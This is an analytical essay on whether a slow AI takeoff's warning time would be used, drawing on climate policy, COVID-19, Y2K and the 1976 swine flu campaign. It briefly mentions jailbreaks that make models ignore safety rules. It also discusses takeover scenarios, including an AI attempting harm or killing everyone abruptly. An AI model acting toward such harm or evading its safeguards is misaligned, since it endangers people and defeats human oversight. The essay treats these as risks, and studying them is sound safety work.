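# Do societies use long warning periods? Climate change, pandemics and the case of a slow AI takeoff

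## What is the claim that warning time for AI would be wasted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. Researchers in AI safety, who work on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm, use the term "takeoff" for the period in which such machines would go on to surpass people. Nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be, and researchers have long argued about it. Many find the idea of a gradual one reassuring, because a takeoff spread over years would let engineers and governments see trouble coming. Others argue that a few years of warning about AI might do little good, because societies had decades of warning about climate change and pandemics and did too little with it.

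### Takeoff, warning period, warning shot

In a slow takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far greater ability over years, in plain view. In a fast takeoff, this takes hours to months, which leaves little time to react. A slow takeoff is like a flood that builds over several days, giving people time to move their cars and fill sandbags. They would not have that time if a dam broke.

Writers define a slow takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Daniel Kokotajlo recounts in a note for the research group AI Impacts, kept the word "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and called those lasting months or years "moderate", so most of what people now call slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within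 a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a drastic economic change. He expects a slow takeoff because a cruder version of any invention is easier to build than the finished one, and a cruder AGI would have almost as large an effect. In his view, the world would already look very strange by the time the powerful version arrived.

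The warning period starts when experts credibly warn of a danger and ends when nobody can prevent its worst harm any longer. For the town, it starts when the hydrologists publish their forecast and ends at the last hour in which more sandbags could still hold the water. The end is easy to miss. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that, with AI, people might pass the point of no return without realising it and live on happily for a while with the outcome already fixed.

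A warning shot is a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger is real, such as a spring flood that fills a dozen cellars and reveals a leak in the embankment. Some definitions require the event to make people more worried. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by increasing concern about it. For Kokotajlo, in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), it is any event that makes a substantial share of governments, researchers and other relevant people much more worried, and he allows that a very good book could do it. Both definitions exclude events that nobody heeds. The looser definition is more useful here because the dispute is about whether anyone would heed such an event.

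### Why more time looks like more safety

The standard argument for preferring a slow takeoff is that it leaves time to fix problems. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives the example of jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Today, when developers find out about a jailbreak, they patch it in the next version. In a slow takeoff they could keep doing this, learning from each failure before a stronger system appears. In a fast takeoff they might have to close every such hole in advance, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready. A slow takeoff also gives companies and governments time to agree on rules.

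Besides the speed of a takeoff, CeSIA considers its continuity, meaning whether abilities grow along a predictable curve or in jumps. A slow takeoff full of jumps would leave plenty of time but rather little foresight, since engineers might learn less about this year's model from a safety measure that worked on last year's. A slow takeoff also gives laggards time to catch up, which probably means more developers and harder coordination. All the benefits listed depend on somebody using the time.

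### The argument in five steps

The pessimists seldom write their argument out in full. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay partly in dialogue form (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability), comes fairly close. One speaker, Bob, expects small catastrophes before large ones and trusts humanity to respond in proportion. The other, Alice, replies with the record on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Leaving nuclear weapons aside, the reasoning goes like this:

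1. A slow takeoff would give years of visible warning.
2. Climate change and pandemics gave decades of warning.
3. Societies left those warnings largely unused.
4. AI resembles climate change and pandemics in the ways that decide whether people use a warning.
5. So societies would largely waste the extra time that a slow takeoff gives.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Premise 4 is an analogy, and the conclusion cannot do without it.

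Premise 1 is a forecast, and it is less certain than the word "slow" suggests. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model is reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Three years is slow only compared with a takeoff of days. Steady technical progress could also go unnoticed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part grows quickly from a tiny base, so total output hardly changes until AI is about to dominate it. Economic statistics would then give little warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, rejects the premise. In a published exchange about Christiano's views, he said that he expects growth to stay near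 5% a year until an AI kills everyone almost at once. If he is right, there will be no slow takeoff to waste, and the argument matters only to people who were counting on one.

Dates settle premise 2 well enough, but premise 3 is harder to assess because "unused" needs a standard of comparison. Warming has continued and COVID-19 killed millions, but neither fact shows what the warnings achieved. Showing that requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted on the warnings. The choice of examples also creates a selection problem. Climate change and pandemics come to mind because they went badly, while people tend to stop discussing dangers that governments dealt with early.

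The analogy in premise 4 has a plain version, in which AI is similar enough to the older threats for the same failures to recur, and a bolder one, in which AI is harder, so failure on an easier problem is even stronger evidence. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), by Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the bolder line. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Public money often pays for this work, and Soares says it has little support beyond a handful of researchers who find it interesting, whereas AI has enormous commercial backing and the case that it could cause a catastrophe is much more abstract. He argued that if governments would not stop gain-of-function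 research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they will not coordinate on AI. Alice similarly argues that AI moves faster than the older threats, that experts agree less about its danger, and that it makes money until disaster strikes.

Readers of Soares's post objected that he had generalised from one failure. One listed cases of strong or sensible government action, including the response to the millennium computer bug, the tracking of asteroids and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Another argued that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one, because it is large and uneven. The second objection seriously weakens the bolder version of the claim, which assumes that a state's performance declines smoothly as problems get harder. It has less force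 against the plain version, which assumes only that AI is one of the things governments handle badly.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky published in 2017, offers an explanation of why people who can see a warning might fail to act. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each student looked to the others to see whether this was an emergency, while trying to appear calm.

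A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. Yudkowsky claims that nothing short of a working AGI will serve as a fire alarm for AI. He expects earlier signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, one could conclude either that machines were approaching general intelligence or that chess needed less of it than people had thought. Yudkowsky thinks the lesson was mostly the latter.

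Yudkowsky argues that expert opinion will not supply the alarm either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these anecdotes because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often experts get it right. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was fifty years, but argues that the two situations feel the same from inside. Better evidence comes from a survey he cites of 352 machine learning researchers. Their aggregate forecast for machines able to do all human work was 121 years under one wording of the question and 44 under a slightly different one.

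The essay's other argument bears more directly on a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" holds that an institution that would respond well to the next shock would already be doing most things right. His example is that a country careless enough to guard its bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not become competent after a hundred million of those numbers leak. If the law holds, extra warnings add little, however clear they are. But he only illustrates the law and doesn't count cases. Any institution that reformed after a disaster is evidence against it, at least in its strict form.

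Events since 2017 have supported the essay only in part. Yudkowsky imagined late sceptics saying that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation with a person. Machines now converse fluently, and in *People will try to make ASI* Alice says that this already feels about normal to many people, as one would expect if milestones stop impressing people once they are reached. But *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early safety arguments often assumed the public would see no meaningful sign of misbehaviour before a catastrophe, and that the uneven abilities of current systems make this assumption look weaker. Ambiguous warnings now seem fairly likely, though they may persuade few people. An AI's first bungled attempt at harm would look amateurish, even endearing, according to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, and onlookers could as easily conclude that nothing bad had happened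 as that they had narrowly escaped.

### Krakovna's three tests

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, considered the advantages people expect from a slow takeoff and asked whether governments had used the same advantages against COVID-19.

- **Learning from experience.** The world had already met SARS, a related disease that spread much less successfully. Countries learned some lessons from it but failed to carry them over to a virus with different properties, such as transmission by people without symptoms. General AI may differ from its weaker predecessors in a similar way, so that a remedy for the earlier systems does not transfer.
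- **Acting on warning signs.** Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and most governments still did not stock up on medical supplies. Western countries then had at least a month in which to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the epidemic spread in China, and most did not. Krakovna found this especially discouraging because the measures were cheap and the danger was tangible and widely recognised.
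- **Reaching consensus.** As late as March 2020 people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. A timely response meant acting before agreement existed and risking the charge of overreaction. She expects the same with AI, and she expects Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm to stay missing even if the takeoff is slow.

The test on warning signs conflates two warnings of very different lengths. A month's notice of a virus already spreading resembles an AI takeoff lasting months. The years of general warning before 2020 are a better match for a slow takeoff, and societies failed to prepare during them.

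Krakovna called the post fairly speculative. Unless institutions improve, she wrote, a slow takeoff should not be expected to turn out well by default, and it was "not clear" to her that it would be much safer than a fast one. She thought rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, or might break the old ones first. Other researchers disputed the analogy in their replies, and Matthew Barnett has forecast that regulation will grow along with AI's effects on society. In notes she added later, Krakovna stood by the analogy and listed more failures, including travel bans against the Omicron variant after it was already spreading within the countries that imposed them. But she thought governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This is a modest counterexample to the law of continued failure, and it gave her some hope that institutions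 improve with practice, at least on warnings like those they have faced before.

### Worth nothing, or worth less than hoped

The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, society would put almost none of the extra time to effective use, so a slow takeoff would be no safer than a fast one. In the weak form, society would use some of the time well, but less than optimists hope. If it used only a fifth of a five-year warning effectively, it would still have a year of useful time, while a one-month takeoff offers a month at most. So anyone who holds only the weak form should still prefer a slow takeoff, unless slowness brings enough dangers of its own, such as too many developers to coordinate.

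Soares stands near the strong form. He summarised what efforts to reform pandemic policy had achieved as "approximately nothing", though he had some sympathy for the idea that advisers who failed in 2021 might carry more weight twenty years on. Krakovna holds the weak form, but this position moves towards the strong one if institutions stay as they are. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) arrives at something like the weak form. It lists eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about effective action, including that the public blames AI for the event and that a policy is ready. An AI-assisted pandemic could fail on blame, since investigators might never establish where the pathogen came from, and on backlash, since governments would probably turn to AI for help in fighting it. The paper describes it as quite plausible that no warning shot will draw an adequate response,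 and concludes that nobody should wait for one.

One clear case of a society making good use of a warning about a comparable danger would refute the strong form. The weak form is compatible with several such cases, so testing it means estimating how much of each warning people used. The two forms also have different implications for anyone who wants to help. If u is zero whatever anyone does, only work finished before the takeoff is useful. If u is low because institutions are slow, badly informed or captured by interested parties, raising it is worth the effort, and how far people can raise it depends on what held them back in the earlier cases.

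## How can one tell whether a warning was used?

Whether a society wasted a warning depends on what one compares the outcome with. Suppose a town receives a flood forecast. The flood would ruin 1,000 houses if nobody acted, and 200 if everyone worked as hard as possible from the moment of the forecast. People start late, and it ruins 600. The town did fairly well compared with the counterfactual baseline of doing nothing, since the warning saved 400 houses, but it failed compared with the best feasible response, which would have saved another 400. If ten people also drowned, anyone who puts irreversible harm first will give less weight to the houses.

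People who call climate change "largely unaddressed" usually compare the response with the best feasible one, while those who speak of partial success compare the outlook with a world that did nothing. The two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

Let N be the harm if nobody acts, A the actual harm and B the harm under the best feasible response. Acting on the warning averted (N − A)/N of the harm, which for the town is 40%. The share of the avoidable harm that people averted is (N − A)/(N − B), which for the town is 50%. This is the u on which the strong and weak forms of the pessimists' claim disagree. Nobody can observe N or B. Estimating N requires a guess about what would have happened if nobody had acted, and B depends on what one thinks people could have managed. Someone who believes that politics allowed nothing better sets B equal to A, and then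 any response that averted some harm scores 100%.

### A grid for comparing cases

Five entries make the different dangers roughly comparable.

| Entry | What counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Year of first credible warning | Experts describe the danger and how it would arise, in a form that other experts can check | Earlier hunches, which often look prophetic only afterwards |
| Year of first binding measure | A law, treaty or order obliges somebody to reduce the danger; a decision to study it does not count | Voluntary work, which may start earlier |
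| Share of the harm averted | (N − A)/N, given as a range where N is in dispute | Luck, and help from other countries |
| Irreversible loss | Deaths, extinctions and damage that nobody can repair | Losses that past delay has already made certain but that have not happened yet |
| Cost of acting | Money spent, plus any harm the measures did | Side benefits, such as better equipment |

The gap between the first two dates shows how fast a society moved, but moving fast is only a merit if the danger was real.

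### The Year 2000 bug

The share of harm averted is the hardest entry to fill in, as the Year 2000 computer bug (Y2K) shows. Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, at about a dollar a byte around 1960, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). A computer might therefore read 2000 as 1900. By early 1999 engineers had already found faults in medical devices, water and electricity controls and runway lighting.

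John Koskinen, who led the American Y2K repair effort, estimated that the world spent $200 billion on fixes, half of it in the United States (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). Other estimates run to $500 billion. Very little then went wrong. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists late Medicare payments, credit card companies that billed people twice, trouble with emergency phone lines in several places, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. Staff fixed most of the faults quickly.

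The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a danger look exaggerated. The Daily Omnivore's *Preparedness Paradox* (2022), a blog entry, gives the example of a pandemic, where people don't see the mass deaths that good preparation prevented. Y2K followed the same pattern. A New Zealand official told the NZ Herald that people afterwards called the threat a "beat-up because nothing went wrong", although a hospital had found faults in the automatic drips that gave patients drugs.

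But one would expect a quiet New Year both if the repairs worked and if there had been little to repair, so the quiet alone supports neither explanation. The paradox can also serve as an excuse. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that officials who backed a large programme ran little risk, since they could always credit the programme if nothing happened. Places that prepared less provide better evidence.

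Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that had done little to prepare. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He argues that people should have waited and repaired most systems only if they broke, and done the expensive advance work only on the few that had to keep running.

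Defenders of the spending have several replies:

- **Less exposure.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) noted that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, which had plenty of computers. If anything, he says, the old machines of less advanced countries should have failed most.
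- **Hidden failures.** Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems, according to the Deseret News. Thirty-two countries, Germany and Australia among them, reported no incidents to the official international centre, though reliable news services had found some there.
- **Late work.** The committee thought that it had underestimated how much countries repaired in the last two months of 1999. Many also simply set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.
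- **Borrowed repairs.** Companies sent software patches round the world, so the countries that prepared protected those that did not, as an article in The Conversation argues.

The last reply matters most for judging what would have happened if nobody had prepared. If Italy was free riding on American patches, its quiet January shows only what happens when one country does little while others do a lot. Quiggin answers that borrowed patches would hardly have been enough if safety really required checking vast numbers of individual devices, and that if borrowing worked, Australia should have borrowed too. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but it can't apply to every country, because somebody had to write the patches.

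The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from the committee itself. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial equipment, to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The committee still judged the spending justified, given what it had known in 1998 and early 1999. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported another defence, from Congressman Stephen Horn, that company boards would never have wasted hundreds of millions of dollars on a false problem. Quiggin's account of incentives weakens this argument, since a company that skipped the work and then suffered a failure would almost certainly have lost in court, while nobody sued a company for spending too much.

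Y2K repairs to payment systems and other old software probably prevented a good deal of trouble, while checks of lifts and vending machines probably prevented little. Nobody worked out how much of the work was useful. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its 17-page report did not attempt to compare costs and benefits.

In the American row of the grid for Y2K, the credible warning would date from 1996 at the latest, when Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a congressional study. The first binding measure would be the 1998 presidential order to federal agencies. The two Acts that followed dealt with disclosure and lawsuits and did not order companies in general to repair anything. But Americans had been spending money on the problem since 1995, so the date of the first binding measure makes the response look slower than it was. Irreversible loss was close to nil, and the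 cost was about $100 billion. The share of harm averted can only be given as a wide range.

### Forgotten successes and forgotten false alarms

People remember failures better than averted disasters, and a Slate retrospective in 2009 remarked on how quickly the world had forgotten Y2K. Even careful collections of warnings can have this bias. Every case in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) was a danger that people had warned about and nobody had prevented. The second volume (2013) covers mostly the same kind of case, but PreventionWeb counted five stories in it that show the benefits of responding quickly.

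False warnings are also forgotten, which distorts the record in the other direction. Anyone who studies only dangers that proved real knows how each one turned out, so ignoring a warning looks foolish. Heeding one looks cheap, because the money spent on dangers that never existed is left out. Governments at the time received both kinds of warning and could not easily tell them apart. A fair assessment would also credit them for the false warnings they rightly ignored.

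In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to find out how common false alarms are. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, and then individual studies if no review existed.

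| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, global warming |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella as a cause of autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which may form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
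| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms were a cancer warning about the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did far less damage than feared. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions.

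The count shows that many complaints about false alarms are mistaken, since nearly a third of the dangers that critics dismissed, including acid rain and ozone loss, turned out to be real. It cannot show what share of all warnings are false, because the sample came from critics' lists and not from a record of expert warnings. The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low by leaving out unsettled cases. If all of those proved harmless, the count could rise from 4 to as many as 36. The definition also excludes alarms that regulators rightly ignored, such as the one about vaccines and autism, although those are examples of governments handling warnings well. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

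### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976 a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. One theory at the time held that major flu epidemics came about every eleven years, so after those of 1946, 1957 and 1968 the next seemed due before the end of the decade. Scientists had also never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. The decision to make a vaccine had a deadline too. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the year's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and then could not have started again for several months. Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and had recommended the vaccination campaign,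 so he is not a neutral witness.

One member of the expert committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus returned, but Sencer and others thought distributing it would then take too long. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. About 450 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, after their injections (Smithsonian Magazine, *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine 'Fiasco'*). More than 30 of them died (History News Network, *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*). Officials halted the campaign in December.

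Hansen and Tickner put the cost of the vaccination campaign at roughly $225 million, including about $100 million for the lawsuits that followed. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only money, the campaign was worth the money if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6% and the vaccine would have prevented all of the loss, or above about 12% if it would have prevented half. Given what scientists believed in March, it was easy to accept that the chance was that high. Sencer and Millar still hold that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong even in hindsight.

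The decision to keep going is harder to defend. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and the scientists running the campaign knew this. The false alarm also reduced trust somewhat, and when a new swine flu appeared in 2009, people cited 1976 as a reason for caution about another mass vaccination.

### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may also underestimate how people will respond to warnings. Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) argues that people often predict disaster because they underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin, and Y2K.

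Schubert gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts. This confusion can be useful. People expect somebody to act, so they easily dismiss a warning about what will happen if nobody does, whereas a flat prediction of disaster can frighten them into preventing it.

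Y2K is an awkward example, though, because the forecasts of catastrophe could have been too gloomy for two different reasons. The forecasters may have underestimated the response or, if Quiggin is right, overestimated the bug. The failed forecasts are evidence of how well societies use warnings only if the repairs averted a catastrophe.

Readers replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew failed to fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, private traders trusted that the authorities had brought recessions under control. Schubert answered that he had claimed only that people on average expect more sleepwalking than there is, not that it never happens. He distinguished this from the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity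 always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Schubert considers sleepwalk bias one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, though stronger reasons on the other side may outweigh it.

In response to the counterexamples, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, people cannot clearly see it coming, it does not feel urgent enough to displace other concerns, conflict or free riding gets in the way, or the problem proves technically harder than expected. A slow takeoff would remove the first condition but could leave the others in place, and Schubert named AGI as a danger that may be hard to see.

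One reader pointed out that testing the idea would require a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to assemble because anyone can think of examples on either side. Schubert suspected that people who work on the risk of human extinction might share the bias, but that they might also have thought about it enough to overcorrect. He warned them against relaxing because of it, since a prediction that people will respond well to a threat can also be self-defeating.

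## Has the response to climate change failed or partly succeeded?

Pessimists often cite climate change as an example of a wasted warning. Whether the example is fair depends largely on how much the world would have warmed if nobody had acted, and researchers disagree sharply about that.

Carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal, oil and gas builds up in the air, and much of it stays there for centuries. Warming therefore depends roughly on the total that people have ever emitted, so the planet keeps warming even if annual emissions stop rising. Cutting emissions slows the warming, but it continues until they fall nearly to zero.

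### Forty years from warning to obligation

In 1965 a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution with an appendix on CO2. They expected the amount of CO2 in the air to be about 25% higher by 2000, which they thought might be enough to change the climate measurably. They discussed offsetting the warming, for instance by scattering reflective particles on the sea, but did not propose burning less fossil fuel. The report did not require anyone to act.

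The 1979 Charney report estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and 3°C is still the usual best estimate. The US National Academy of Sciences had asked a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to check the early climate models, at a time when Exxon's scientists were studying the same question. In the foreword, Verner Suomi pointed out that the oceans would delay the visible warming, so a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

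In June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming already under way was not a chance fluctuation. His testimony made front-page news. Later that year governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science, but this did not require anyone to cut emissions.

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change obliged its members to report their emissions. It also obliged rich countries to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to the 1990 level, but it set no firm targets because the United States had opposed them.

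The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first climate treaty with binding cuts. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, partly because senators feared that competitors would free ride, and the United States never ratified it. The protocol took effect only in 2005. In 2011, Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and announced that it would leave.

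The 2015 Paris Agreement, which covers nearly every country, commits its parties to hold warming well below 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C (Hindustan Times, *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*, 2026). The treaty is legally binding, but the obligations it places on each government are mainly procedural. Each government must submit a pledge, renew it every five years and report on its progress. Governments choose the size of their own pledges and face no penalty for missing them.

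Forty years passed between the first official warning and the first international obligation to emit less. Some countries acted earlier, such as Finland, which introduced a carbon tax in 1990. But the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force after it was signed, more than twice as long as the three-year AI takeoff that Davidson forecasts.

### The case for failure

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' plans with what their temperature goals require. In October 2026 it concluded that there was no longer any chance of holding warming to 1.5°C without significantly exceeding it. The lowest warming path it still considers possible peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to the summary reprinted in the environmental blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (Desdemona Despair, 2026).

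UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with further warming after that. Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries met all their pledges and kept up a similar effort, and about 2.1°C if they also kept their looser net-zero promises, the Mail & Guardian (2026) reported. These are central estimates, and researchers put the chance of more than 3.4°C on the present path at 10%, according to The New Indian Express' *Global temperature set to cross 2°C by mid-century* (2026).

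To follow the lowest path, the world would have to emit 18% less in 2030 than in 2025, and 45% less in 2035. The pledges add up to cuts of 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Only six members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. One of them is India, which can meet its target while its total emissions rise, because the target is relative to the size of its economy.

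Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' policies, reaches nearly the same figure by its own method. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, up slightly from 2.6°C, and reports that action has stalled for five years because advances and retreats cancelled each other out. The United States accounts for much of the retreat. It has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned and ended tax credits for solar and wind projects, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

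The Global Carbon Project, an international team that keeps the world's CO2 accounts, expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall partly to the energy shock from the Iran conflict, which cut oil use. Coal emissions rose. Total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, are still expected to grow from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. People can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

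Diplomacy did no better. The members of the 1992 convention meet every year, and their 2026 conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement, known as a cover decision. The hosts had proposed a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block one. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama and several island states rejected the text. A late, veiled reference to phasing out fossil fuels did not change their minds. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab states, had argued for keeping every solution available, including carbon capture.

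The collapse is weaker evidence of failure than the headlines suggested. The countries that blocked the text thought it was too weak, and a cover decision would not have required any country to cut emissions. Delegates adopted many smaller items, and about 80 countries signed a voluntary target to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). But the collapse does show that the convention's members could not all agree to name the main cause of climate change 34 years after the convention.

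### The price of five more years

UNEP estimates that five more years of CO2 emissions at the current level would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Current emissions are 42.8 billion tonnes a year, which comes to 214 billion over five years. As a rule of thumb, every 100 billion tonnes adds about 0.05°C.

Greenhouse gas emissions grew by about 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting methane and other gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

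1. Working backwards from 58.4 billion tonnes at those growth rates gives about 35 billion in 1990.
2. Adding up the 36 years from 1990 to 2025 gives about 1,700 billion tonnes.
3. CO2 made up about 73% of the 2025 total. If its share was similar throughout, people emitted about 1,250 billion tonnes of CO2.
4. At 0.05°C per 100 billion tonnes, that caused about 0.6°C of warming.

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C so far, and over 40% of that, about 0.6°C, comes from CO2 emitted after Hansen testified. Most of that 0.6°C was unavoidable, because nobody could have stopped all emissions in 1990. If the world had held emissions at their 1990 level, which is the aim the convention set for rich countries, it would have emitted roughly 300 billion tonnes less CO2 and would be about 0.15°C cooler.

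By coincidence, this is close to the 320 billion tonnes that UNEP estimates people will have to remove from the air this century to return to 1.5°C. That is more than 4 billion tonnes a year. New methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which is less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. Planting forests removes far more, but clearing other forests releases about twice as much as planting removes.

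### The case for partial success

Resources for the Future (2026), an American research institute, no longer considers the 1.5°C goal plausible, but it says the world has had some success in lowering the path of emissions. The main evidence is that projected warming under current policies has fallen from nearly 4°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement to just under 3°C ten years later, according to Apolitical's *Off Target*, a summary of UNEP's 2025 report.

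Some of the movement in these figures comes from changes in method. UNEP's projection fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that to new methods. The projection for a world that meets its pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report quoted in Daily Sabah, attributed the rise to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. A separate UNEP report on overshoot, covered by Argus Media, gave 2.6°C under current policies, compared with 2.8°C in the October report. Changes of one or two tenths of a degree therefore mean little, but a fall of about a full degree is too large to explain this way.

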